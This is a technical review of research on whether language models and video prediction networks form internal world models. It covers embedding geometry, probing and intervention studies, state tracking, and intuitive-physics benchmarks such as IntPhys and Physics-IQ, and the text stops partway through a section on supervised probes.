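Suppose we count how often each pair of the names Oslo, Berlin and Rome appears within a few words of each other in a large collection of text. The counts below are invented. Chance alone would give 60 in every cell.

| | Oslo | Berlin | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 180 | 100 | 60 |
| Berlin | 100 | 180 | 100 |
| Rome | 60 | 100 | 180 |

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, measure the association between words $i$ and $j$ by

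$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

where $P_{ij}$ is how often the two words occur together and $P_iP_j$ is how often they would do so by chance. A count of 180 gives an association of 1, a count of 100 gives 0.5 and a count of 60 gives 0.

Subtracting each city's association with Rome from its association with Oslo gives 1 for Oslo, 0 for Berlin and −1 for Rome. Multiplying by 9 and adding 50.9 turns these into latitudes of 59.9, 50.9 and 41.9 degrees. The true latitudes are 59.9, 52.5 and 41.9. The two constants come from the latitudes of Oslo and Rome, so only Berlin tests the method, and its estimate is 1.6 degrees too low. The calculation is a weighted sum of associations, and a linear probe also computes only a weighted sum.

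Word embedding models such as word2vec are older and simpler than large language models. They give each word one fixed list of numbers and learn only from counts like these. To a good approximation, the lists are made up of the main patterns of variation in $M$, strongest first. For the three cities, once we subtract the average, the strongest pattern is 0.71, 0, −0.71, the same north–south line as before. A weaker pattern, 0.24, −0.47, 0.24, separates the middle city from the two ends, which bends the line into a curve.

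Karkada and colleagues prove that something similar happens whenever the association between two words depends only on how far apart they are in space or time. For the months of the year, with $t$ as the number of the month, the list for each month is, up to a constant factor,

$$\big(a_1\cos\tfrac{2\pi t}{12},\ a_1\sin\tfrac{2\pi t}{12},\ a_2\cos\tfrac{4\pi t}{12},\ a_2\sin\tfrac{4\pi t}{12},\ \dots\big)$$

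The first two numbers put the months on a circle, and the later ones add ripples. In Wikipedia, the association between months falls off roughly exponentially with the time between them, so the sizes $a_1, a_2, \dots$ shrink steadily and a plot of the two strongest directions shows a plain circle. Years form an open curve because, unlike months, they don't repeat.

The researchers found the predicted shapes both in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of large language models. For the 48 contiguous US states, they calculated what the embeddings would look like if how often two states were mentioned together depended only on the distance between them. The strongest patterns in this calculation varied gradually across the country, and the patterns in language models looked much the same.

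Such a map need not depend on sentences that mention two of its items together. Karkada and colleagues deleted all the month–month counts from the Wikipedia statistics, and the months still formed a circle in the right order (they left out May, which is also a verb). Deleting these 144 counts changes little because the time of year affects thousands of others, since words like "ski" and "beach" occur more often with some months than with others. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

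This work extends *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues, 2025), which derived the well-known arithmetic of embeddings, such as king − man + woman ≈ queen, from the co-occurrence of words with yes-or-no attributes. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) generalised the argument to other symmetries and used it to explain why language models arrange celestial objects on a sphere. The basic idea is older than these models. In 2009, Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan recovered rough geography from the statistics of language, and Louwerse and Nick Benesh later did the same for the fictional Middle-earth using *The Lord of the Rings*.

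The proofs cover word embeddings but not transformers, which also adjust each word's representation to its context. For example, when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the arrangement of the months in a language model's activations becomes more circular from layer to layer, and the theory doesn't explain how. Still, a linear map of the world in a language model's activations is much less surprising after this work than it was in 2023.

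### Telling a learned map from an inherited one

A map inherited from word statistics can still be a world model in the basic sense if the network uses it to predict words. It is unclear, though, whether the model has learned anything that one couldn't read just as simply from those statistics. One could check by fitting the same probe to word embeddings trained on the same text and comparing the errors on held-out countries, but Gurnee and Tegmark compared their language models only with each other. They note that earlier studies of word statistics covered only a few hundred famous cities and found fairly weak correlations. This suggests that the larger models add something, but the studies differ in too many ways to say how much.

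Places that people often mention together for reasons other than distance would be especially informative. Suppose a popular flight route raises the count for Oslo and Rome from 60 to 140. Their association rises to 0.8, and the same subtraction now puts Oslo at 0.2 and Rome at −0.2, a fifth of their former distance apart. A map inherited from co-occurrence counts should therefore place London and New York too close together. A model that inferred positions from statements about distances and routes should show a smaller error or none.

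Counts for pairs of cities also can't show which end of the line is north. If every writer swapped "north" and "south", none of the nine numbers in the table would change, but the correct map would be upside down. In a probing experiment, the labels supply the direction, but a model that answers questions about direction must get that information from somewhere else, such as sentences that state it or words like "fjord".

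*Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to such a test. The researchers gave language models descriptions of the relative positions of places in a simulated city, and the models then correctly answered questions about pairs whose relation they hadn't seen. For example, if the bakery is described as north of the school and the school as north of the station, a model has to combine the two descriptions to place the bakery relative to the station. Counting how often the names occur together would give a rough distance at best. The models' activations also matched the layout of the city. The same models learned which roads connect from descriptions of journeys, and planned routes between places that no journey had linked.

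### Objects in a story

A model can store a city's location in its weights because the location hardly ever changes, but it has to work out the contents of a chest in a story from the story's text. If the chest contains only a key and a character takes it out, the model has to infer that the chest is now empty.

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, tested BART and T5, two older language models trained to restore missing pieces of ordinary text. The researchers trained them further to continue two kinds of transcript. The first kind gives instructions for pouring liquids between beakers, and a probe did only modestly better on it than the assumption that nothing changes. The second comes from TextWorld, a text adventure with rooms, chests and keys, where a linear probe had to recover facts such as whether the chest is open and what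 is in it.

| Source of the prediction | Beakers fully correct (%) | TextWorld objects fully correct (%) | Whole TextWorld states correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, trained further on the transcripts | 75.5 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| T5, ordinary text only | 74.1 | 94.3 | 38.9 |
| Network trained on the transcripts only | 62.8 | 81.2 | 14.4 |
| Untrained network | 64.9 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Assumption that nothing changes | 62.7 | 74.1 | 9.7 |

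The second and third rows show that most of the ability comes from ordinary text. A network that learned only from the transcripts represented the beakers no better than an untrained one. The results are much clearer for TextWorld than for the beakers, but the probe still got at least one fact wrong in nearly half the TextWorld states.

They then edited the activations. One text describes somebody draining the first beaker, and another describes somebody draining the second. They replaced the first text's activations for the second beaker with those from the second text. If the model uses these activations, it should now treat both beakers as empty, a situation that neither text describes. After the edit, 75.4 percent of the instructions that T5 generated made sense with both beakers empty, compared with 37.9 and 29.1 percent for the two original texts. For BART, the figure rose to 57.7 percent,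 from 20.4 and 16.1. This is good evidence that the models use what they represent about each beaker. It comes from simple artificial text, though, and Li, Nye and Andreas leave open whether the models' mistakes come from wrong representations or from failing to use correct ones.

Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, made a similar claim about space for Llama-3.2, a newer model with 3 billion weights. They gave it short descriptions such as "The cup is above the table", and linear probes recovered the spatial relation from its activations almost perfectly. In the activations' main directions of variation, "above" and "below" pointed opposite ways, and adding the directions for "above" and "right" gave nearly the direction for "diagonally above and to the right". The average cosine between such sums and the corresponding diagonal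 directions was 0.99 there, but only 0.40 in the full activations.

When the researchers added one of these directions to the activations and asked the model where the object was, it named the intended position in 74.3 percent of trials. The success rate was 100 percent for "above", "below" and "left", 79 percent for "right", 62 percent for "in front" and 5 percent for "behind".

This seems weaker evidence for a spatial model than the beaker experiment, where the model had to combine an action with an earlier amount to get a result. Here, the description contains the word "above" and the answer is the same kind of word, so a model could pass by storing the word and repeating it. A better spatial test would put a cup above a book and the book above a box, edit the cup's position, then ask about the cup and the box.

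Stories also have characters, whose beliefs and intentions are part of the state. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) asked in *On Emergent Social World Models* whether language models use the same internal parts to reason about people's mental states and to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. They describe their evidence that the parts are shared as suggestive.

### Programs and what they do

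Because a program has an exact meaning, it is easier to say what a model should have learned from it. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, used Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid, turns, and picks up or puts down markers. They trained a transformer from scratch on 500,000 texts. Each text shows five grids before and after a program runs, followed by the program itself, but never shows where the robot is while the program runs.

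By the end of training, 92.4 percent of the programs the network generated for new pairs of grids were correct. Jin and Rinard recorded the network's activations after each command it generated, and trained probes to predict from them the robot's position, its direction and whether an obstacle was in front of it. The probes' accuracy rose with the share of correct programs over the second half of training.

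As with the first Othello probes, the activations might contain only a list of the commands so far, from which the probe computes the robot's position. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed the meanings of the commands, in one version swapping "turn left" and "turn right". They worked out where the robot would be under the new meanings and trained new probes to predict this from the same activations. If the activations contained only a list of commands, the new probes would do as well as the original ones.

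| Probe | Real meanings (%) | Left and right swapped (%) | All five commands reassigned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| Small nonlinear | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Larger nonlinear | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The probes were always more accurate with the commands' real meanings than with the altered ones, so the activations contain more than a list of commands. In the last column, part of the drop may come from a harder task, because four of the five commands turn the robot, compared with two in the real language. Swapping left and right is a fairer comparison because it makes the task a mirror image of the original, and the larger probe lost only 1.7 points under that swap. That probe evidently does much of the interpreting itself, so the linear probe gives better evidence.

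Jin and Rinard also report that the network represents states of the program before it has written the commands that lead to them. They compare the probe's predictions with a baseline that assumes the robot's true current state won't change. The larger probe scored higher than this baseline two commands ahead (77.3 to 75.6 percent) but lower one command ahead (79.2 to 83.9 percent). Unlike the baseline, the probe isn't given the true current state, which counts in its favour, but the evidence for planning is still thin.

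The change of meanings, which the paper calls an intervention, changes only what the probe has to predict. Nobody edited the network's activations, so this study doesn't show that the network uses the robot's position.

### How a transformer can follow many changes

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied how a language model can follow a long series of changes. They trained networks to track the order of three or five objects as they were shuffled, like cups in a shell game. Many other problems, including tracking the state of any finite automaton, reduce to the five-object case. The training sequences had 100 shuffles, with the correct order of the objects as the target after each one. This stage is supervised as this report uses the term, although many of the networks had first learned to predict ordinary text.

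Going through the shuffles one by one would take about one layer per shuffle, and the main network in the study has only 12 layers. Another method is to combine neighbours. Two shuffles in a row amount to a single shuffle, so one layer can merge them in pairs, the next can merge the pairs into fours, and so on:

$$a_1a_2a_3a_4 = (a_1a_2)(a_3a_4)$$

Seven layers are then enough for 100 shuffles, since $2^7 = 128$. Activation patching showed that the later the layer, the more of the beginning of the sequence it left unused, as expected if the model uses this method. Probes recovered the correct order for sequences whose length roughly doubled with each layer. The researchers found no sign of step-by-step simulation.

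Some networks added a shortcut. Any shuffle can be made by swapping two objects at a time, and for a given shuffle the number of swaps is either always odd or always even. A network that counts the odd shuffles can immediately rule out half of the possible final orders, and needs the slower method only to choose among the rest. Networks with this shortcut generally did worse on sequences longer than those in training. Which method a network learned could depend solely on the order of its training examples. Earlier training on text also affected Pythia models, which mostly learned the slower method alone if they had that training and the shortcut if they did not. GPT-2 models split about evenly in both cases.

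This bears on the dispute about Othello-GPT, whose eight layers can't carry out 60 board updates one after another. A network can track a long series of changes exactly without stepping through them or relying on a collection of unreliable rules. However, merging works well for shuffles because two of them combine into one equally simple shuffle, whereas the combined effect of two Othello moves depends on the whole board. Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether language models use this method for situations described in ordinary language.

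### Layouts that form in context but go unused

The models in the beaker experiments used at least part of what they represented, but *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which models mostly don't. Lepori and colleagues assigned unrelated words to the points of a grid, so that "city" might be next to "wing". They then took a long random walk over the grid and gave language models the list of words along the way. Core Francisco Park and colleagues had shown in 2025 that the activations for the words gradually rearrange to match such a grid. Lepori and colleagues confirmed this in four open models, three versions of Google's Gemma 3 and one of OLMo 2.

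The models reliably chose a word adjacent to the last one on the grid when they had to continue the walk directly, but they often failed when the walk was in a user's message and they had to give the next word in their reply. The two cases differ by only a few formatting and instruction tokens, and the activations during the walk matched the grid equally well in both.

A harder task adds about ten examples of a rule after the walk. Each example pairs a word with the one two steps below it on the grid, and the model has to apply the rule to a new word. The best scores on four-by-four grids were around 40 percent. Scores were similar when the rule was one step down, but a model can get about 33 percent on that version by picking any word that was next to the given one during the walk.

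The models could learn the rule, since some exceeded 75 percent on the same grids when the prompt listed every word's coordinates. The problem appears to be that they represented the layout during the walk but didn't carry it over to the examples, where the task required it. The words' activations matched the grid less well in the examples than during the walk. Lepori and colleagues call such a representation inert. Under the definition used here, it isn't a world model for that task, even if a probe can read it well.

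They then tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Some did much better when the words lay along a line, but accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models made almost no mistakes when the prompt gave the coordinates, and they could usually tell that a walk came from a grid. When the researchers suppressed the written reasoning, Pro got worse, while Flash sometimes got considerably better. All four models date from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about the best models now. The method should stay useful for longer, because it tests whether a model has a layout separately from whether it can use it.

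### Predicting the results of actions

The studies described so far look for a representation of the world, or a simulation of it, inside a model that does something else. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model itself as the simulator. The model receives a situation in a text environment and an action, and has to write what happens next, which makes it a world model in the sense used in reinforcement learning. Across five environments, models with enough training predicted consistent results, and they improved steadily with more data and more weights.

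The predictions also helped other models perform better. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, checking actions against the predicted results before carrying them out improved GPT-4o's performance by 5.5 percent. In a game about science experiments, an agent that started from such a model before reinforcement learning did 15 percent better. The gains depended on the environment's complexity and on how much of the possible behaviour the training data covered. Coverage also mattered for the Manhattan network, which learned more from random walks than from shortest paths.

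These data record actions along with their results, which Pearl's argument requires and Sutton finds missing from ordinary text. The study therefore shows that predicting text can produce a simulator when the text records actions and their results. It doesn't show how much of this ability a model gets from books and web pages.

*Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?* (Menaged, Lior and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the model choose its own experiments. The hidden world is a deterministic finite automaton, the same kind of object as the street map of Manhattan. For example, a two-state automaton can accept exactly those strings of letters that contain an even number of a's. The model can check whether the hidden automaton accepts a given string, or propose a complete automaton and check whether it is correct.

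Performance fell sharply as the number of states grew. Models that reason at length did much better than those that don't, but they still planned their questions badly, overlooked evidence they already had and proposed automata that didn't fit it. Classic algorithms for this problem, which need no training, were more reliable and used fewer questions. This test measures a different ability than the probes do, because a model could accurately represent the worlds in its training data and still be poor at discovering a new one.

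### Proofs of open theorems

By late 2026, language models had proved theorems that mathematicians had left open for decades. Nobody had written these proofs before, so language models can do more than retrieve existing text. The proofs are also strong evidence against any version of the shortcut explanation on which language models should fail whenever a problem goes beyond their training data.

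Success at written reasoning doesn't show what a model represents internally. A model that reasons in writing has most of the state on the page, like a mathematician who writes down every step of a proof. In the story about the key, the text never says that the chest is empty, so the model has to infer it. A model could be excellent at problems where the state is written down but unreliable when it has to infer the state.

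The proofs also don't show what self-supervised learning can achieve alone, because the models that found them were further trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct solutions. That training may have created the abilities needed to find the proofs, or only brought out abilities that prediction had already created.

Comparing the same model before and after reinforcement learning helps to separate these views. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues did this for open models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The models solved more problems after reinforcement learning when given one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when given many attempts. This suggests that the training had mostly made good solutions more likely rather than adding new ones. The same year, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with reinforcement learning for much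 longer and on more varied tasks, and it solved some problems that the original model failed however many attempts it was given. Whether reinforcement learning adds new solutions therefore seems to depend on how much of it a model gets. Outside researchers cannot repeat the comparison on the models behind the new theorems, because those models are not open.

Both studies measured accuracy but didn't examine activations. Menaged and colleagues' comparison of reasoning and other models can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because those models also differ in other ways. A more direct experiment would run Lepori and colleagues' grid task on one model before and after reinforcement learning. If the grid appeared in the activations both times but only the later version could apply the rule, we could attribute the grid to training on prediction and its use to reinforcement learning.

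## Networks trained to predict video

A network trained to predict video has to learn how objects fall and collide from changes in the picture, whereas language models learn this from people's descriptions. Researchers mostly test video networks on simulated or staged scenes, where they know what should happen next, because nobody can write down the full state of a filmed kitchen. They check whether the network continues the scene correctly, or whether its prediction error rises when something impossible happens.

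### Filling in pictures or filling in activations

One self-supervised method generates the missing frames themselves. Most current video generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. A separate network first compresses the video into a smaller grid of numbers. The training procedure then adds random noise to the frames that the network has to predict, and the network estimates what the noise was. In one common form, the loss is

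$$L_{\text{gen}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x+\sigma\epsilon,\ \sigma,\ c)\rVert^2$$

where $x$ is the compressed frames to predict, $c$ the opening frames, $\epsilon$ the noise and $\sigma$ its strength. To make a video, the network starts from pure noise and removes it a little at a time. Different noise leads to different videos, so the network can show one sharp outcome and need not produce the blurred average that LeCun objected to. VideoMAEv2, a network that appears in several tests below, works more simply. It hides patches of a clip and fills in their pixels directly.

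LeCun favours the other method, joint-embedding prediction, in which the network predicts activations instead of pixels. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, describe how Meta's V-JEPA does this:

1. Take a clip of 16 frames, about three seconds long, and hide large blocks of the picture for the whole clip.
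2. Run the visible part through a network called the context encoder.
3. Run the whole clip through a second network, the target encoder, and keep its activations for the hidden blocks.
4. Have a third network, the predictor, estimate those activations from the context encoder's output.

With $V_C$ for the visible part and $\bar V_C$ for the hidden part, the loss is the sum of the absolute differences:

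$$L_{\text{JEPA}} = \lVert\, p_\phi(f_\theta(V_C)) - f_{\bar\theta}(\bar V_C)\,\rVert_1$$

This loss has a useless perfect solution. If both encoders output the same constant for every clip, the predictor is always right and the network has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. V-JEPA discourages it by not training the target encoder on the loss at all. Its weights $\bar\theta$ are instead a slow average of the context encoder's weights $\theta$:

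$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \alpha\bar\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta$$

At the start of training $\alpha$ is 0.998, so the target encoder moves 0.2 percent of the way towards the context encoder at each step. The context encoder can't lower the loss by directly making its own targets easier. The constant solution still exists, though, and Garrido and colleagues shortened their training schedule because the encoders otherwise begin to collapse near the end. Other methods add a penalty to the loss when an activation hardly varies from clip to clip, and *LeVJEPA* (2026) aims to train on video without the usual heuristics.

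Predicting activations lets the encoder leave out details nobody could predict. But some unpredictable details matter, such as whether a ball rolled left or right, and V-JEPA still makes only a single prediction about them. To deal with such cases, *VJEPA* (2026), a similarly named variant, predicts a probability distribution over activations.

### Balls inside and outside the training range

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, tested whether diffusion models learn laws of motion. They simulated a ball rolling at constant speed, two balls colliding, and a thrown ball falling. For each kind of motion, they trained new networks with 22 to 310 million weights on 30,000 to 3 million videos. Each network received the first three frames of a video, which are enough to work out the speeds, and generated the rest. The researchers measured the balls'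 speeds from the generated pixels.

For constant motion within the training range, the average speed error was 0.022 for the smallest network with the least data and 0.012 for the largest with the most. Measuring speed from a correct video gives an error of 0.010, so the largest network had almost no room to improve. For sizes and speeds outside the training range, the large network's error was 0.427, and scale didn't help. A medium-sized network's error was 0.433 with 30,000 training videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

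In this task, the ball simply moves the same distance in each frame. The networks evidently learned something narrower than this rule. When the training speeds were 1 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4, a ball that started at a speed in between tended to speed up or slow down towards one of those ranges in the predicted video. When the gap was narrower, the networks mostly predicted the motion correctly. They also handled collisions with unseen combinations of speeds that lay between those in the training data, but not with combinations beyond them.

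In another experiment, the network trained only on videos of fast balls. Half the videos were mirror images, so the balls moved in both directions. When the network was then shown the opening frames of a slow ball rolling right, it sometimes predicted that the ball would reverse direction, though no ball did so in the training videos. Kang and colleagues conclude that the network imitates the most similar training video instead of applying a physical law.

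They then tested which properties such a network uses to match new cases to old ones. They trained one on red balls and blue squares, then gave it the opening frames of a blue ball. In its predictions, the ball turned into a square. A red square likewise turned into a ball, and this pattern held in all 1,400 tests, so the network gave colour priority over shape. Tests of other pairs of properties gave the order colour, size, speed, shape. In the test of colour against size, for example, the object changed size and kept its colour in all 202 cases.

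As with Marcus's even numbers, two rules fit all the training data: "things keep their shape" and "blue things are square". The experiment therefore shows an inductive bias like the texture bias of image classifiers, which also give shape the lowest priority. It doesn't show that the network would ignore shape if the training data made shape matter.

Networks did much better on new combinations of familiar objects, where more varied training data and a larger network both helped. Kang and colleagues built scenes in which a red ball and four out of eight kinds of object, such as jars, bars and sticks, fall and hit each other. That gives 70 possible sets, and they kept ten for testing. People judged 67 percent of the generated videos physically wrong when the network had trained on 6 sets, 18 percent after 30 sets and 10 percent after 60. For a smaller network trained on the same 60 sets, the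 figure was 24 percent.

These small networks each learned from one artificial world, and the study measured only their output. Real video contains far more kinds of motion, so fewer everyday scenes fall outside the range of a generator trained on it. Realistic-looking output doesn't show whether such a generator has learned any law that holds beyond that range.

### Filmed experiments

Saman Motamed and colleagues introduced Physics-IQ, a test that uses real recordings, in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025). They filmed 66 experiments with solids, fluids, heat, light and magnets, such as a tennis ball rolling into a rubber duck. They ran each experiment twice and filmed it from three angles. A video generator gets the opening of a recording, or just the last frame of that opening and a description, and must produce the next five seconds. Their main finding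 was that how realistic a video looks is a poor guide to whether its physics is right.

Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, checked the test and corrected it. Of the 198 recordings that serve as test cases, 69 had descriptions that were wrong or too vague to predict the outcome from, and 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment. They also changed the score. Three measures of overlap compare where, when and how strongly things move in the generated and the real video, and a fourth compares the pixels. Let $v$ be such a measure for the generated video and $r$ the same measure for the second recording of the experiment. The score for one case is

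$$s = \frac{1}{4}\left(\min\!\Big(1,\frac{r_{\text{pixel error}}}{v_{\text{pixel error}}}\Big) + \sum_{\text{3 overlaps}} \min\!\Big(1,\frac{v}{r}\Big)\right)$$

A generator therefore gets the maximum score if its video matches the first recording as closely as the second recording does. If the two recordings overlap by 60 percent and the generated video overlaps with the first by 30 percent, that measure contributes half its maximum. The table gives the scores of six generators, multiplied by 100.

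| Generator | Original descriptions | Rewritten descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.7 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 31.7 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 34.8 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos 3 | 23.3 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 (April 2026) | 15.7 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 23.8 | 25.3 |

All six scores are far below 100, but the generators lose some points for reasons that have little to do with physics. Sora 2 improved so much with the new descriptions largely because they stopped it from moving the camera, and camera movement makes every measure unreliable. A generator also loses points for an outcome that differs from the recording but is equally plausible. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing generators than for measuring how well any of them models physics.

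In October 2025, shortly after its release, Sora 2 scored 40.6 in a single run with the original descriptions, which would put it at the top of the table. By December it scored 16.0. Whatever the reason for the change, a result for a commercial generator applies only to the version tested at the time.

### Surprise at impossible events

Psychologists test what babies expect by showing them two scenes that are alike except that something impossible happens in one, such as a ball rolling behind a screen and never coming out. Babies tend to look longer at the impossible scene. Garrido and colleagues gave V-JEPA a version of this violation-of-expectation test. They hid the later frames of a clip instead of blocks of the picture, so the training loss measured how wrong V-JEPA was about what came next. They averaged this error over the clip and counted V-JEPA as correct if the impossible clip had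 the higher error. V-JEPA received no training for the task.

On the benchmark IntPhys, which covers objects that vanish, change shape or jump from place to place, V-JEPA identified the impossible clip in 98 percent of pairs. Untrained copies scored close to chance, 50 percent. On a larger private set of these videos, V-JEPA's error rate was below 0.3 percent for all three kinds of event, compared with 12.5 to 30 percent for people. It scored lower on two broader benchmarks, GRASP (66 percent) and InfLevel (62 percent). VideoMAEv2 did little better than untrained networks, as did two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were asked which clip was impossible.

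A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of instructional videos, repeated many times, still got more than 70 percent of IntPhys pairs right for every property. The kind of video mattered more than the amount, since a version trained only on short clips of people handling objects scored near chance. On GRASP, V-JEPA clearly beat untrained networks on tests of whether objects fall without support, but not on tests of whether they pass through each other or move when hit. Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions are too rare in the training videos.

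For every network they compared, they also chose the number of opening frames that gave the best score for each property. They report that fixing this number lowers V-JEPA's scores only a little. *Time-JEPA* (2026), however, used a fixed two opening frames on GRASP and measured 50.7 percent for the original V-JEPA. The 66 percent therefore depends on details of the procedure, though perhaps not only on the number of opening frames.

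*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), a harder version of the original benchmark, gave a much less favourable result. It uses realistic scenes and moving cameras, and hides objects for longer. Its videos come in groups of four, so that an object's movement alone doesn't show whether an event is possible. For example, a ball that keeps rolling straight is normal on an empty path but impossible if there is a brick in the way.

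| Network | What it predicts | IntPhys (%) | IntPhys 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Activations | 98.3 | 53.8 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Activations | 87.2 | 57.5 |
| Cosmos-4B | Compressed frames | 85.4 | 49.4 |
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels | 59.4 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Text | 55.8 | 52.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text | 56.4 | 55.6 |

People scored 96.4 percent on IntPhys 2. Most of the networks' scores are the best of about a dozen runs with different settings, so even their small lead over 50 percent is probably inflated.

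The first column also weakens the case for predicting activations. Garrido and colleagues compared V-JEPA with a network that fills in pixels. Cosmos, however, predicts compressed pictures, as video generators do, and it did nearly as well as V-JEPA 2. The networks differ in size and data, so the comparison isn't clean, but generating video doesn't prevent a network from passing the older test.

### What the error responds to

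A high prediction error can have many causes. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) separates what an object does from whether that motion is physically possible. In its simulated scenes, a sphere drops towards either a solid platform or an opening, then either stops at the height of the platform or keeps falling. Stopping is possible only on the platform, and continuing to fall is possible only over the opening.

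V-JEPA 2 had a higher average error for stopping than for falling, so its prediction was closer to a fall whether or not there was a platform in the way. Results from the opening alone would have suggested that the model had knowledge of gravity. Hristov and colleagues also used other scenes to set an error threshold above which a clip counts as impossible. This threshold gave the right answer 80.7 percent of the time over the opening and 27.1 percent on the platform, and it flagged about 69 percent of the normal clips as impossible. In other videos, shifting the colours throughout a clip lowered the error, although the physics stayed the same.

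Surprise when an object vanishes in full view is weak evidence of a world model, because a network needs only to predict that the next frame will look like the last one. Surprise at events involving objects behind a screen is better evidence. V-JEPA has to keep track of the hidden ball and predict roughly when it will come out, which a static map can't do. Its error rate on those IntPhys pairs was below 0.6 percent, so in simple scenes it has at least a small orrery. V-JEPA isn't a simulator, because it takes no actions as input. A simulator would also have to predict a different outcome when someone takes the platform away, and V-JEPA 2 didn't do this in the one scene where Hristov and colleagues tried it.

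*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal activations of V-JEPA 2. Probes for whether an IntPhys clip is possible had near-chance accuracy in the early layers, rising to between 85 and 95 percent about a third of the way through the network. The direction of a moving ball became readable at the same depth, while its speed was readable from the start. The activations for possibility and direction lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces, whereas a classical physics engine would use one record of an object's motion for both.

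The two tasks do rely on some of the same attention heads. When Joseph and colleagues stopped certain heads at that depth from combining information from nearby places and moments, the network became much worse at physics and at telling shuffled clips from normal ones, but it could still name the objects in photographs. This suggests that V-JEPA 2 uses local motion to make several separate judgments, which is closer to Othello-GPT's many small rules than to a model that people would recognise as physics.

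The largest version of VideoMAEv2 showed a similar rise in probe results, although its prediction error had hardly distinguished possible from impossible clips. A network can therefore hold this information even when its prediction error doesn't reflect it, so comparing the errors of V-JEPA and the pixel predictor only partly compares what they have learned. On IntPhys 2, Hristov and colleagues' linear probes did find a difference, with 57.9 percent for V-JEPA 2 and 49.2 percent for VideoMAEv2, but neither result is impressive.

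V-JEPA's error is an imperfect measure of physics, but it can still be useful. According to *PhysForce* (2026), rewarding video generators for clips with a low error raises their Physics-IQ scores and makes their videos look more plausible to people. *PhysForce* measures the error only in the parts of the picture that should change, and screens out clips that are nearly static or visually degraded. Otherwise, a generator could earn the reward without improving its physics.

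### Inside two Atari simulators

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) studies IRIS and DIAMOND, two networks that, unlike those discussed so far, have to predict what an action leads to. Both learn to predict the next frame of an Atari game from earlier frames and the player's actions, so that a reinforcement learner can practise in the predicted game. IRIS turns each frame into 16 tokens and predicts the next frame's tokens with a transformer. DIAMOND generates the next frame by diffusion.

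Zhang fitted probes to predict values stored in the game console's memory. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, linear probes recovered the ball's horizontal position with an $R^2$ of 0.85 from IRIS and 0.81 from DIAMOND, and its vertical position with an $R^2$ of 0.58 and 0.57. In Pong, which has a simpler picture, probes on both networks reached at least 0.95 for the ball's position. In Breakout, probes also recovered the paddle's position and the score almost perfectly, but probes on the raw pixels did just as well.

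For the ball, raw pixels gave an $R^2$ of −1.31, which is worse than always guessing the average position. The probe must have overfitted, so comparing the networks with this baseline overstates how well they do. The part of IRIS that turns frames into tokens gave 0.83, and the transformer after it added only 0.02. Most of this map therefore comes from compressing single frames. A simulator also needs the ball's velocity, which Zhang didn't probe for.

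Zhang then pushed IRIS's activations in Breakout along the direction of each probe. Larger pushes changed the predicted tokens more, with correlations of at least 0.96, which Zhang takes as confirmation that IRIS uses the directions. This evidence seems much weaker than that from the interventions on Othello-GPT. Pushing activations further in almost any direction should change the output more, and Zhang measured how much the prediction changed, not whether the ball moved to the position set by the edit. The effect for the ball was also small, about a sixteenth of the effect for the paddle. A fairer test would compare the push with one in a random direction, then read the ball's position off the predicted frame.

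### Labels as an extra signal

Supervised and self-supervised learning can also work together. Zahorodnii (2025), in *Improving World Models Using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes*, trained recurrent networks on Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird has to fly through gaps between pipes. The networks received 180 distances from the bird to the nearest obstacles, compressed into eight numbers, instead of pictures. They learned to predict the next set of these numbers from the current one and the player's action. Some networks also had to make three facts readable by a linear probe: the bird's height, vertical speed and angle. Their loss was

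$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda \sum_{k,t}\big(W_k r_t - f_{k,t}\big)^2$$

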